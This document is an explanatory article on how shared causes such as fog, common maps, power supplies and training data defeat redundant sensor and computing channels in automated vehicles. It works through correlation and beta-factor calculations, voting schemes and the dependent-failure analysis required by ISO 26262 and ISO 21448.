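# Common-cause failures that defeat redundancy in automated driving

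## What redundancy is meant to do and how a shared cause undoes it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving, from watching the road to steering and braking. Such systems contain a lot of redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform the same function. A robotaxi, for example, may carry two computers, two braking systems and several kinds of sensor that cover the same stretch of road, so that one of them can fail without causing a crash.

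Redundancy works when the spares fail at different times. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables or misleads several of them together. Thick fog, a wrong map, a faulty software update or a loose earth cable can each do this. Judging whether a car's backups are real therefore requires knowing how the car drives and what its paired parts have in common.

### How the car drives

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design as a pipeline that starts with sensing, in which each stage passes its result to the next. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the strengths and weaknesses of each sensor. Cameras record colour and fine detail, but they can only estimate distance from geometry, and glare and bad weather degrade them. Lidar builds a three-dimensional point cloud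 by sending out laser light and measuring its return, but fog and rain scatter the beam. Radar works similarly, using millimetre radio waves. It measures speed as well as distance and copes well with darkness and most weather, but signals that bounce off several surfaces can produce ghost targets.

Perception turns the raw data into objects, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead and drifting left. Localization works out where the car is, often by matching live sensor data to an HD map, a stored, centimetre-scale map of lanes, edges, signals and signs. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, maps each new area in this detail before its cars operate there. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and actuation turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. An error in one stage can cause errors in later ones.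 If perception misses the cyclist, prediction can't estimate where she will go, and the planner can choose a path through the place where she is riding.

Some newer systems combine these stages in one neural network. Tesla did so in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which runs from camera input to vehicle controls. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, stresses that such systems still have structure, though it is learned, so the names of the stages remain useful for explaining them. But the change matters for redundancy because a single network has few places where an engineer could add a duplicate part, so the duplicate has to be another whole system.

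A conventional design mostly duplicates the sensors, the actuators and the power supply. Waymo lists a secondary computer that can bring the car to a safe stop, independent collision-avoidance systems, a second steering motor with its own controller and power, a second braking system, backup power sources, and two inertial measurement systems (which track the car's own motion) that cross-check each other. The list includes no second map and, apart from the collision-avoidance systems, no second way of interpreting the scene.

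Waymo (2026) describes lidar and radar as the redundancy for conditions in which a camera's view is limited. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the car's computer to "two independent engines" that normally share the work, with either able to take over from the other. The same post describes a custom chip that takes in the raw camera, lidar and radar streams, and models that fuse them. Fusion can give a better picture than any single sensor, but it also means that data from three physically different sensors pass through chips of one design, and an error in that design can affect all three.

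### With nobody to take over

Ordinary driver assistance needs much less redundancy. The industry grades automation from 0 to 5 on a scale set by the engineering body SAE International. Up to Level 2, the driver supervises all the time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. From Level 4 up, the car has to manage by itself. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* that driver assistance can be fail-silent, meaning that it switches itself off when its sensors fail and leaves the driving to the human. A Level 4 car can't do this because it can't count on a driver to take over.

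The problem already arose with BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains it by starting with plain lane keeping, where a simple limiter caps how hard the system can steer. This prevents the violent failures, and the driver corrects the gentle ones. One lapse every 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and road tests can measure that rate.

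The requirement becomes much stricter without an attentive driver. In an example with illustrative numbers, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle stopped between two lanes, and the automated car behind can be allowed to fail to react at most once in two million such cases. Showing this directly would take about two million trials without a failure, which nobody can stage. The engineers' solution is three channels, one each for camera, lidar and radar, with emergency braking whenever two of the three request it. This redundancy keeps the car safe when a sensor misses something, and it also makes the requirement practical to test. Testing it this way depends on the channels failing separately, and Werling and colleagues call them only "(mostly) independent".

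*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires a minimal risk maneuver when a failure prevents the system from driving. In this maneuver, the car brings itself to a standstill in the safest place possible, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 100 km/h takes about seven seconds and nearly 100 metres, during which the car must still be able to find the lane, detect what is in it and brake.

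A remote operator does not replace a human driver. The European Commission allows the operator to request a stop, or to confirm a maneuver that the car proposes while stationary, but forbids the operator to drive. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the first worldwide regulations for driverless systems require them to match or exceed a competent human driver.

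### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | A chain of sensors, computing and software that can perform the driving task, or a safe stop, by itself | The cameras and their computer bring the car to the kerb with the lidar switched off |
| Redundancy | Having more than one means of performing the same function | A second braking system stops the car after the first loses pressure |
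| Diversity | Making redundant channels different in design, data, physics or supplier, so that they are less likely to fail together | A lidar backs up the camera, in place of a second camera of the same model |
| Independence | One channel's failure does not change the probability of the other's | A miss by the camera channel gives no hint about whether the lidar channel missed too |
| Common-cause failure | Two or more channels fail from one shared cause | Dense fog hides a pedestrian from cameras and lidar together |
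| Cascading failure | A failure in one element then causes another element to fail | A camera heater shorts, the voltage sags, and the lidar's computer restarts |
| Malfunction | Something departs from its design intent | A camera's image freezes |
| Performance insufficiency | A hazardous limit of a system that works as designed | A detector in perfect order misses a pedestrian in fog |

The kind of duplicate that helps depends on whether the danger is a malfunction or a performance insufficiency. A second camera of the same model protects the car when the first one's image freezes, but in fog both cameras work properly and deliver the same grey picture. Performance insufficiencies are also harder for the system to detect. The Commission requires the system to diagnose its own faults and failures, and a self-test can catch a frozen image, but a detector that overlooks a pedestrian triggers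 no fault code. The system must also recognise when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain (the roads, weather, light and speeds for which its makers designed it), but this helps in fog only when the fog is thick enough for the system to recognise it.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers performance insufficiencies. EU law similarly distinguishes functional safety from operational safety. Werling and colleagues think this split works poorly for Level 3 cars. They argue that ISO 26262 relies on resolving every error that is discovered, but no perception system can locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre under every combination of conditions. Real cases can also involve both kinds of problem. Possenti and colleagues use a separate category, "synergistic" faults, for causes that act in combination. A broken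 heater in front of a camera is a plausible example, because the heater has malfunctioned but the view mists over only on cold, wet mornings.

Engineers can build diversity into redundant channels without making them independent. Independence is a statistical property of how the channels fail, so it has to be checked. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), which concerns instrumentation and control in nuclear plants, states that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them.

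Sources differ on how cascading failures relate to common-cause failures. *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014) distinguishes a cascade, in which one disruption produces the next, from a common-cause failure, in which one cause disrupts several systems at the same time. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) allows a common cause to trigger faults either simultaneously or in a cascade. For cars, the stricter separation seems more useful because the remedies differ. A fuse or a partition can interrupt a cascade but does not protect against a common cause such as fog.

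### An example car and what its channels share

An imaginary car with two driving channels illustrates the problem. Channel A uses cameras, and channel B uses lidar and radar. Each has its own computer and its own programs for perception, localization, prediction and planning, and a selector determines which channel's commands reach the steering and brakes. If the active channel fails, the selector switches to the other, which either continues driving or performs a minimal risk maneuver. Both channels use the same HD map. When the car encounters a situation it cannot resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, it can request remote assistance from people who answer its queries or suggest an action but do not steer it directly.

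The two sensing channels come from *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), a paper written at Intel. Weast objects to the usual practice of merging all the sensors into a single channel, because a system designed to rely on all of them may not cope when mud covers the front camera. If each of two sets of sensors were enough to drive the car, the car could keep driving without the other set.

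Lidar and radar probably cannot drive the car alone, since neither can read the colour of a traffic light. Channel B can follow a lane and brake for a pedestrian, but at a junction with signals its best option may be to stop short. Cassel and colleagues call this incomplete redundancy, meaning that each sensor contributes only part of the information the car needs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) sensibly concludes that the capabilities and failure conditions covered are a better measure of redundancy than the number of sensors.

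Even with separate sensors and computers, the two channels have a good deal in common:

- They use the same map. If road crews moved a lane last night, it is in the wrong place for both channels.
- One selector stands between them and the wheels, and a selector that sticks on the failed channel wastes the healthy one.
- Power may reach both computers through the same battery connection, and one clock may time-stamp all their data.
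- Their programs may run on the same type of chip and operating system, call the same mathematical library, and receive updates on the same night.
- The perception networks may have learned from recordings of the same drives. If hardly anyone on a mobility scooter appears in those recordings, both networks have had little practice with one.
- The same specification governs both. A hazard that nobody wrote down is missing twice.
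- Both work in the same weather, light and road dirt, and from nearly the same vantage point, so a parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car.
- Remote assistance depends on one mobile network and one pool of staff, whichever channel has the problem.

A block diagram with A and B in separate boxes shows very little of this. Tracing such links properly takes a formal analysis, but the list alone casts doubt on the calculation that usually accompanies a two-channel design.

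Suppose that each channel fails once in 10,000 hazardous encounters, meaning situations in which a wrong response would lead to a crash. If the channels are independent, the chance that both fail in the same encounter is the product:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

If two redundant channels, A and B, each fail once in 10,000 encounters, A will fail 10,000 times in 100 million encounters. If the failures are independent, B will also fail in one of those 10,000 cases, leaving the car without a working channel once. If a shared cause takes B down in even one in a hundred of A's failures, the car will lose both channels about a hundred times.

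Weast multiplies the hours between failures, so 10,000 hours for each subsystem become 100 million for the pair. Strictly, multiplying hours by hours does not give hours, but the figure works if "at the same time" means "within the same hour". Counting failures per encounter avoids the problem. The calculation is useful because Weast estimates that 100 vehicles can demonstrate 10,000 hours in a few months, but considers even 10 million hours out of reach for the largest fleet. The figure for the pair is therefore calculated without the driving needed to demonstrate it, and depends entirely on the assumption that the subsystems fail independently.

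*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) allows any such reduction in testing only if an analysis either verifies that the channels are independent or includes their dependence in the statistics. The paper also cautions that a fully independent second channel is typically neither economically feasible nor desirable for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking, and this caution is directly relevant to the example car.

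## Calculating what a second channel is worth

The example car loses both channels once in 100 million hazardous encounters only if the channels fail independently. If they don't, correcting the figure requires only one more number, the error correlation ρ.

### Double failures and correlation

Suppose that channels A and B each fail with probability p in a hazardous encounter. Write down a 1 whenever a channel fails and a 0 whenever it copes. Over many encounters, each channel's column of ones and zeros averages p and has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The covariance of the two columns is the amount by which the probability of a double failure exceeds its value under independence:

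covariance = P(both fail) − p²

The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which here is p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the chance that B fails when A already has:

P(B fails, given that A has failed) = p + ρ(1 − p)

With p at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| ρ | P(both fail) | Double failures in 100 million encounters | Chance that B fails when A has | Improvement over one channel |
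|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 101 | 1 in 99 | 99 times |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6,000 | 3 in 5 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | certain | none |

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports a correlation of about 0.6 between small image classifiers with different designs and separate training data.

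The correlation term dominates even at low correlations because it is roughly proportional to p, while the independent term is proportional to p². The two are equal when ρ is p/(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. For channels that each fail once in 10,000 encounters, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the rate of double failures, and at 0.01 the independent term accounts for only one in every 101 double failures. If engineers make both channels ten times as reliable and ρ stays at 0.01, double failures become about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer for independent channels.

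The effect on testing is just as large. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, in their most favourable scenario, showing directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million. With a correlation of 0.01, which the researchers call extremely weak, the number rises back to about 37 billion.

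Channels A and B will rarely be equally reliable, and then ρ can mislead. The general formula is

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose A fails once in 10,000 encounters and B once in 100. If B fails every time A does, it is worthless as a backup, but the correlation between their failures, ρ, is only about 0.1. Anyone given a low correlation should therefore also ask how often B failed when A did.

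### The beta factor and its floor

Engineers of industrial protection systems ran into the same problem decades ago, and their usual answer is the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit it to K. N. Fleming, who introduced it in 1975. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, includes it. The model splits a channel's failure rate λ into two parts:

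λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect only one channel. The second covers common-cause failures, each of which disables every channel at once in the basic model.

Suppose that the computer in each channel develops a hidden fault, one that would stop it from braking when needed, once in 100,000 hours. With β = 10%, a fault that disables all the channels then arises once in a million hours, however many identical channels the car has. Suppose also that a workshop finds and repairs such faults every 1,000 hours. A fault in a single channel will on average have been present for half that interval, so the chance that the channel is dead when needed is λτ/2, where τ is the interval. For two channels, either of which is enough, Rausand and Lundteigen give

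[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The same reasoning extends to three and four channels:

| Identical channels, any one of which is enough | Separate failures | Common-cause failures | Chance that none works when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The second channel makes the car almost ten times safer against this fault. The third removes 5% of the remaining risk, and the fourth does practically nothing. No number of copies can improve on a single channel by more than a factor of 1/β. For two equal channels that rarely fail, β nearly equals ρ, since both are close to the chance that B fails given that A has failed.

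The floor stays flat because the calculation assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. Rausand and Lundteigen note that in practice it often leaves some working. The PDS method, which Norwegian researchers developed for the petroleum industry, multiplies the common-cause term by 0.5 for three channels and by 0.3 for four. In the example, this lowers the floor from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ with three channels and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with four. That is still a small improvement for two extra computers, and the factors rest on expert judgement.

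Finding β is the harder problem. IEC 61508 uses a checklist of 37 questions about matters such as separation, diversity and staff training, and converts the score into a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for logic units. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that nobody has explained the scores, and that fixing one or two weaknesses leaves β unchanged.

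Field data suggest that the usual values of β may be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and classified the failures as independent or dependent. It proposed values of β from 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. For gas detectors, probably the closest equivalent to a car's sensors, the value rose from 7% to 15%. The results varied widely between sites, with some having no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups and others having far too many.

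Govardhan Rao (2026), however, argues in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that the checklist often gives conservative estimates, which lead to unnecessary safety features. Both findings can be true, because they concern different industries and Hauge and colleagues compared their results with a handbook rather than the checklist. Govardhan Rao also found that operational factors caused most common-cause failures in railway records, while the standard concentrates on design. If cars are similar, a β estimated from the design alone will miss many failures caused by operation and maintenance.

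None of these values applies to perception errors. Code of China's *GB/T 20438.6-2006* (2006), the Chinese version of the relevant part of IEC 61508, describes the method as a way to quantify "hardware-related common cause failures". A β of 5% from the checklist may be a fair estimate for two computers on one battery, but it does not estimate how often two neural networks overlook the same pedestrian.

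### Missed dangers, false alarms and voting

So far, failing has meant not responding to a danger, but a channel can also fail by braking when there is no danger. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes a safety-critical miss, in which the system takes a dangerous situation for a harmless one, from a safety-critical ghost, in which it takes a harmless situation for a dangerous one. A ghost can also cause a crash if the car brakes hard at speed with another vehicle close behind.

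How much a second channel helps with each kind of error depends on how the car combines the channels' requests. Suppose that every channel misses 1 in 10,000 dangers and sees a ghost in 1 in 10,000 harmless scenes:

| The car brakes when | Misses, ρ = 0 | Misses, ρ = 0.01 | Ghosts, ρ = 0 | Ghosts, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of two channels asks (1-out-of-2) | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
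| both of two channels ask (2-out-of-2) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| at least two of three channels ask (2-out-of-3) | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With two channels, the designer can suppress either missed hazards or false alarms, but the rate of the other error doubles. Harmless scenes vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so doubling the false-alarm rate matters. A car that assesses a fresh scene every ten seconds would brake unnecessarily about once in 14 hours under the 1-out-of-2 rule. With three independent channels and a 2-out-of-3 vote, this would happen about once in 90,000 hours. If the channels' errors had a correlation of 0.01, the interval would fall to between 900 and 2,800 hours.

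The table's last row gives a range because the result depends on how often a shared cause hits all three channels. Let J be the probability that a given pair of channels errs together, and T the probability that all three do. Adding the probabilities for the three pairs counts a triple error three times, so the vote goes wrong with probability 3J − 2T. This equals J if shared causes always hit all three channels (T = J), and 3J if they only ever hit two at a time (T = 0). The IEC formulas take the lower value. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the same common-cause term for 1-out-of-2 and 2-out-of-3 voting. The PDS method assumes that a cause which has disabled two channels also disables the third half the time, so it doubles the term for 2-out-of-3. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* mentions that a committee draft of IEC 61508 had suggested similar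 correction factors.

Under the 2-out-of-2 rule, correlation slightly reduces the misses. Either channel's miss is enough to prevent braking, so misses that coincide affect fewer encounters than misses that occur separately. exida, a functional-safety consultancy, shows the same effect using the beta factor. A 2-out-of-2 arrangement still misses about twice as many dangers as a single channel, so the reduction is not a good reason to prefer correlated channels.

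The example car's selector doesn't fit any of these rules. It switches to channel B only when it detects a failure in channel A, so if A misses a danger and the selector doesn't detect the failure, the car is only as safe as it would be with channel A alone. To get the 1-out-of-2 figure, the designers must also let channel B brake whenever it detects a danger, even while channel A is driving, which means the car will also brake for B's false detections.

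### The case for multiplying

Defenders of the multiplied figure don't have to claim that channels are perfectly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask only that errors coincide at most c times as often as they would by chance:

P(both err) ≤ c × P(A errs) × P(B errs)

They call this "one side c-approximate" independence. It is one-sided because it limits only the tendency to fail together, so channels that tend to fail at different times easily satisfy it.

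Their design has three subsystems, each built separately on a different technology, which decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem produces a miss with probability at most p and a ghost with probability at most p, and every pair satisfies the condition, the vote produces a miss with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp². For a target of one safety-critical error in a billion hours, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem for on the order of 100,000 hours can replace testing the whole system for a billion hours.

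The argument is more robust than it looks, because the required reliability of each channel grows only with the square root of c. With c = 1, each subsystem may make each kind of error about once in 77,000 hours. With c = 100, meaning joint errors are a hundred times as common as they would be by chance, the figure is about 770,000 hours, which is a lot of driving but far less than a billion hours.

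There is reason to expect c to be small for radar and camera, because different conditions mislead them. Irrelevant metal objects can mislead a radar but rarely a camera, while bad weather can mislead a camera but rarely a radar. Camera and lidar are more likely to fail together, since fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who treat misses and ghosts separately, argue that in fog the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar tends to report ghosts where its light reflects off droplets. A miss in one channel and a ghost in another don't add up to a majority for either error. They add that a lidar reporting many ghosts will make the car slow down, and that an unnecessary emergency stop does little harm at low speed.

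This is a good reason to expect less correlation between camera and lidar than between two cameras, but it doesn't rule out joint misses. The droplets that send light back to the lidar also reduce the light reaching the pedestrian behind them, so the lidar may detect an object that isn't there in one place and miss a person in another. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) applies the idea to a product. The 2017 paper's three authors all wrote it at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems and develops automated ones, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Like Weast, Mobileye objects to merging all the sensors because it thinks this makes them complementary rather than redundant. It splits them as in the example car, and each channel builds its own model of the world. When the company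 described the approach, it was running one test fleet on cameras only and another on radar and lidar only.

Separating the channels has two advantages. A fleet that drives without cameras shows that the other channel can do more than assist, which a block diagram can't show. Engineers can also test and update each channel separately. Mobileye says this testing takes tens of thousands of hours of data, while testing a fused system would take millions.

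That saving depends on the multiplication, and the arithmetic doesn't carry over directly to Mobileye's design. The bound of 6cp² needs a majority among three subsystems, but Mobileye describes only two. Voting between two channels can suppress misses or ghosts, but not both. Each channel is also designed to pass its model through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the company's formal rules on safe distances and right of way. If those rules assume that a pedestrian will wait and she doesn't, both channels will make the same mistake.

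Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, who co-wrote the paper, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works for software bugs, which was presumably his point. But if both phones are in the same pocket and their owner falls into a lake, the water can disable both despite their different operating systems.

### The bound that the argument needs

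The whole argument depends on the value of c, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume rather than measure. They base the assumption on the physics of the sensors, but a full bound would also have to cover everything else the subsystems share.

It also matters whether c stays put as the channels improve. For two equal channels, the formulas for ρ and c give

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

At p = 1 in 10,000, a correlation ρ of 0.01 makes c about 100. If shared causes account for a fixed share of each channel's failures, as in the beta-factor model, ρ stays roughly constant as p falls, so c rises. For the 6cp² bound to meet the target with ρ at 0.01, each of the three subsystems could make each kind of error only about once in 60 million hours. The planned 100,000 hours of testing would then be too short by a factor of several hundred.

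Which of the two stays constant depends on which failures the engineers fix. Suppose that 1% of hazardous encounters happen in fog, and that each channel fails in 1 of every 200 encounters in fog and about 1 of every 20,000 in clear weather. Overall, each channel then fails about once in 10,000 encounters. Suppose also that the channels fail independently of each other within each kind of weather. In 100 million encounters, the car will lose both channels about 25 times, rather than the one time expected if the failures were independent overall, because fog raises both channels' failure rates together. So c is about 25. If the engineers halve the failure rates in both fog and clear weather, c stays at 25. If they eliminate the clear-weather failures and leave the fog failures unchanged, each channel fails half as often, but the 25 double failures remain, so c rises to 100.

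Nearly all of those double failures happen in the fog. A test team that recorded only clear days would find no dependence between the channels and would correctly report c = 1 for those days. The bound therefore has to come from encounters that both channels faced, in the conditions where they fail. Data from two fleets on different roads can show how often each channel fails, but not how often the failures coincide. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that even when both channels record the same drives, proving a correlation low enough for full multiplication takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

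## Finding the causes that two channels share

Engineers can rarely prove from driving data that two channels fail independently, so they also search the design for anything that could make both fail together. This search, called a dependent failure analysis, covers cascading failures as well as common-cause failures. It produces a list of shared causes, with a measure against each and a judgement of the remaining risk.

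### Five steps on the example car

The analysis starts with a drawing of both channels, from the sensors to the brakes, which should also show what each channel can do in which conditions. Cassel and colleagues describe incomplete redundancy, which changes with the surroundings. In daylight, both channels of the example car can detect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. On an unlit road, the cameras may detect her only once the headlights reach her, and until then channel B is working alone. The analysis needs to identify these gaps before it looks for shared causes, which can only defeat redundancy that exists. Cassel and colleagues want each sensor to have a defined responsibility, and they discuss safety contracts that adapt to the conditions. For the example car, such a contract might set a lower speed limit at night.

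The second step is to list every resource, input, environment, process and person that the channels share. Inputs are easy to overlook. In Werling and colleagues' simplified design, the camera, lidar and radar channels each check a safety distance that depends on the car's own speed. Their worked example reasonably neglects errors in that speed, but a wrong value would reach all three channels.

The analyst next asks what each item could do to both channels. Suppose a workshop fits larger tyres and nobody updates the wheel diameter in the software, so the car measures its speed as 57 km/h when it is doing 60. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 19.8 metres to stop, but every channel calculates 17.9. The sensors all work and the channels agree, yet the car may stop two metres too late. A shared cause can also make the two channels fail in different ways. A dip in the supply voltage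 might freeze the image in channel A and restart the computer in channel B, and an analyst who looks only for identical failures will miss this.

In the fourth step, engineers can remove the shared item, give each channel its own, detect the fault, or restrict where the car drives. For the tyres, each channel could estimate the car's speed from its own sensors and compare it with the speed measured at the wheels.

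The last step is to judge the risk that remains, including any new risk from the measure itself. The selector, for example, is a measure against the failure of one channel, but both channels depend on it. In *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262*, Schmid (2021) adapted existing procedures for analysing common failures to cars that must keep driving after a fault. He verified the switching logic separately by model checking, in which a program explores the states that a model of the logic can reach. This can show that the selector switches correctly when it receives a fault signal, but a channel that overlooks a pedestrian does not send one.

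### What the standards require

Part 9 of ISO 26262 contains the car industry's rules for this analysis. It calls the root cause a dependent failure initiator, and the common feature or relationship that lets the cause reach several elements a coupling factor. If a voltage spike damages both computers, the spike is the initiator and their common supply is the coupling factor. Removing either one prevents the shared failure, so engineers who can't eliminate voltage spikes can still keep one from damaging both computers by giving each its own supply. An annex lists classes of coupling factor to look for, including shared resources, shared information inputs, identical components and weak protection against the environment.

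A supplier's claim of freedom from interference is weaker than a claim of independence. In ISO 26262, freedom from interference means only that no cascading failure between the elements can violate a safety requirement, while independence also rules out common-cause failures. A memory partition between the channels' programs helps provide freedom from interference but can't establish independence by itself. Independence in this engineering sense also doesn't by itself establish the statistical independence that the multiplied figure needs.

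Independence can also save a manufacturer money. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest, and sometimes allows two independent elements to share a requirement at lower grades. Werling and colleagues couldn't use this allowance for their three sensor channels, because the standard requires each channel to meet the original requirement by itself, and no perception system can do that with certainty. They therefore argue that every channel must keep its original grade.

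The standard focuses on malfunctions because it starts from a safe specification and covers departures from it. Werling and colleagues use potholes as an example of a hazard this approach can leave out. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, hitting a pothole at full speed isn't a malfunction, so no safety requirement follows.

ISO 21448 fills much of this gap. Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, such as fog or an unusual object, that expose a weakness in perception or decision-making, and they keep looking after release by monitoring cars in the field. But Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into a requirement for each component, and that step has to account for the benefit of a second channel.

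Some shared causes are hard to assign to one standard. Possenti and colleagues point out that miscalibration through ageing, for instance, can belong to either, depending on the analysis. If separate teams work on the two standards, each may reasonably assume that the other has dealt with such a fault. The BMW framework reduces this risk by identifying dangerous vehicle behaviour first, whatever its cause. A single list of shared causes for both standards would also reduce it.

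Three newer documents widen the search:

- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with machine learning and shifts attention from the code to the data and the development tools. Training recordings and labelling software therefore belong on the list of shared items. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes someone has already worked out the performance each component needs.
- ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems as a whole, so it is a natural place to bring the separate analyses together.
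- UL 4600 concerns the safety case. It prescribes no particular architecture, but the developer must argue, with evidence, that the car is acceptably safe, and a claim of redundancy has to stand up within that argument.

None of them supplies a correlation that an engineer could simply insert into the formulas for two channels.

### A small network for stationary objects

One of Werling and colleagues' examples applies directly to channel B. Radar and lidar algorithms sometimes struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background, which makes it more likely that both sensors miss the object. They give no figures for this, but the example shows that sensors based on different physics don't necessarily fail independently.

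The BMW framework represents such dependence in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows usually run from causes to effects, with a set of probabilities attached to each node. For the example car, a small network needs only one cause, S, which records whether the object is stationary or moving. Arrows run from S to a radar miss (R), a lidar miss (L) and a camera miss (C). The probability of any combination is

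P(S, R, L, C) = P(S) × P(R | S) × P(L | S) × P(C | S)

where the vertical bar means "given". The formula assumes that the sensors miss independently once it is known whether the object is moving. Suppose that channel B brakes if either of its sensors reports the object, and that the miss rates are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Object | Share of encounters | Radar misses | Lidar misses | Channel B misses | Channel A misses | Both channels miss |
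|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Moving | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 18 billion |

Over all encounters, the radar misses about 1 object in 92 and the lidar about 1 in 526. In the network, channel B misses about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 48,000 if radar and lidar misses were independent. Channel A also misses 1 in 10,000. Both channels miss the object in about five of every 100 million encounters, compared with one if the channels were independent, and nearly all of these joint misses involve stationary objects.

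A much rarer cause can matter more. If a fault in the shared clock also made both channels react too late in one encounter in a million, each channel's failure rate would rise by only 1%, but the fault would add 100 double failures in 100 million encounters, for a total of about 105. A check that catches 99% of the clock faults would bring the total down to about six. The safety of the pair would then depend largely on that 99%, so the figure needs its own evidence.

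The network reduces the number of trials needed. Werling and colleagues estimate a miss rate as (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), so a sensor that hasn't failed yet doesn't get a miss rate of zero. By this formula, 98 trials without a miss support the lidar's rate of 1 in 100 for stationary objects, and 1,998 support the camera's rate of 1 in 2,000. Testing the double failure directly would take about two million trials. The smaller tests are enough only if the network includes every important shared cause. If low, dark objects tend to defeat all three sensors, they need their own row and separate trials. Werling and colleagues likewise split the data by common cause.

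Deciding which causes get an arrow takes care, because testing one factor at a time can miss a cause that matters only in combination with another. In a simulated exercise by Werling and colleagues, an imaginary team investigates what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle partly blocking the lane. The team first changes one factor at a time, over 100 trials, and concludes that the angle of the blocking vehicle probably doesn't matter. It then tests all combinations of the factors in 96 trials and finds that the angle does matter. In the formula used to simulate the data, the angle has no effect at the low speed setting and a large effect at the high setting, but the first experiment varied the angle only at low speed. A team could miss a shared cause in the same way, for example if rain causes trouble only at night.

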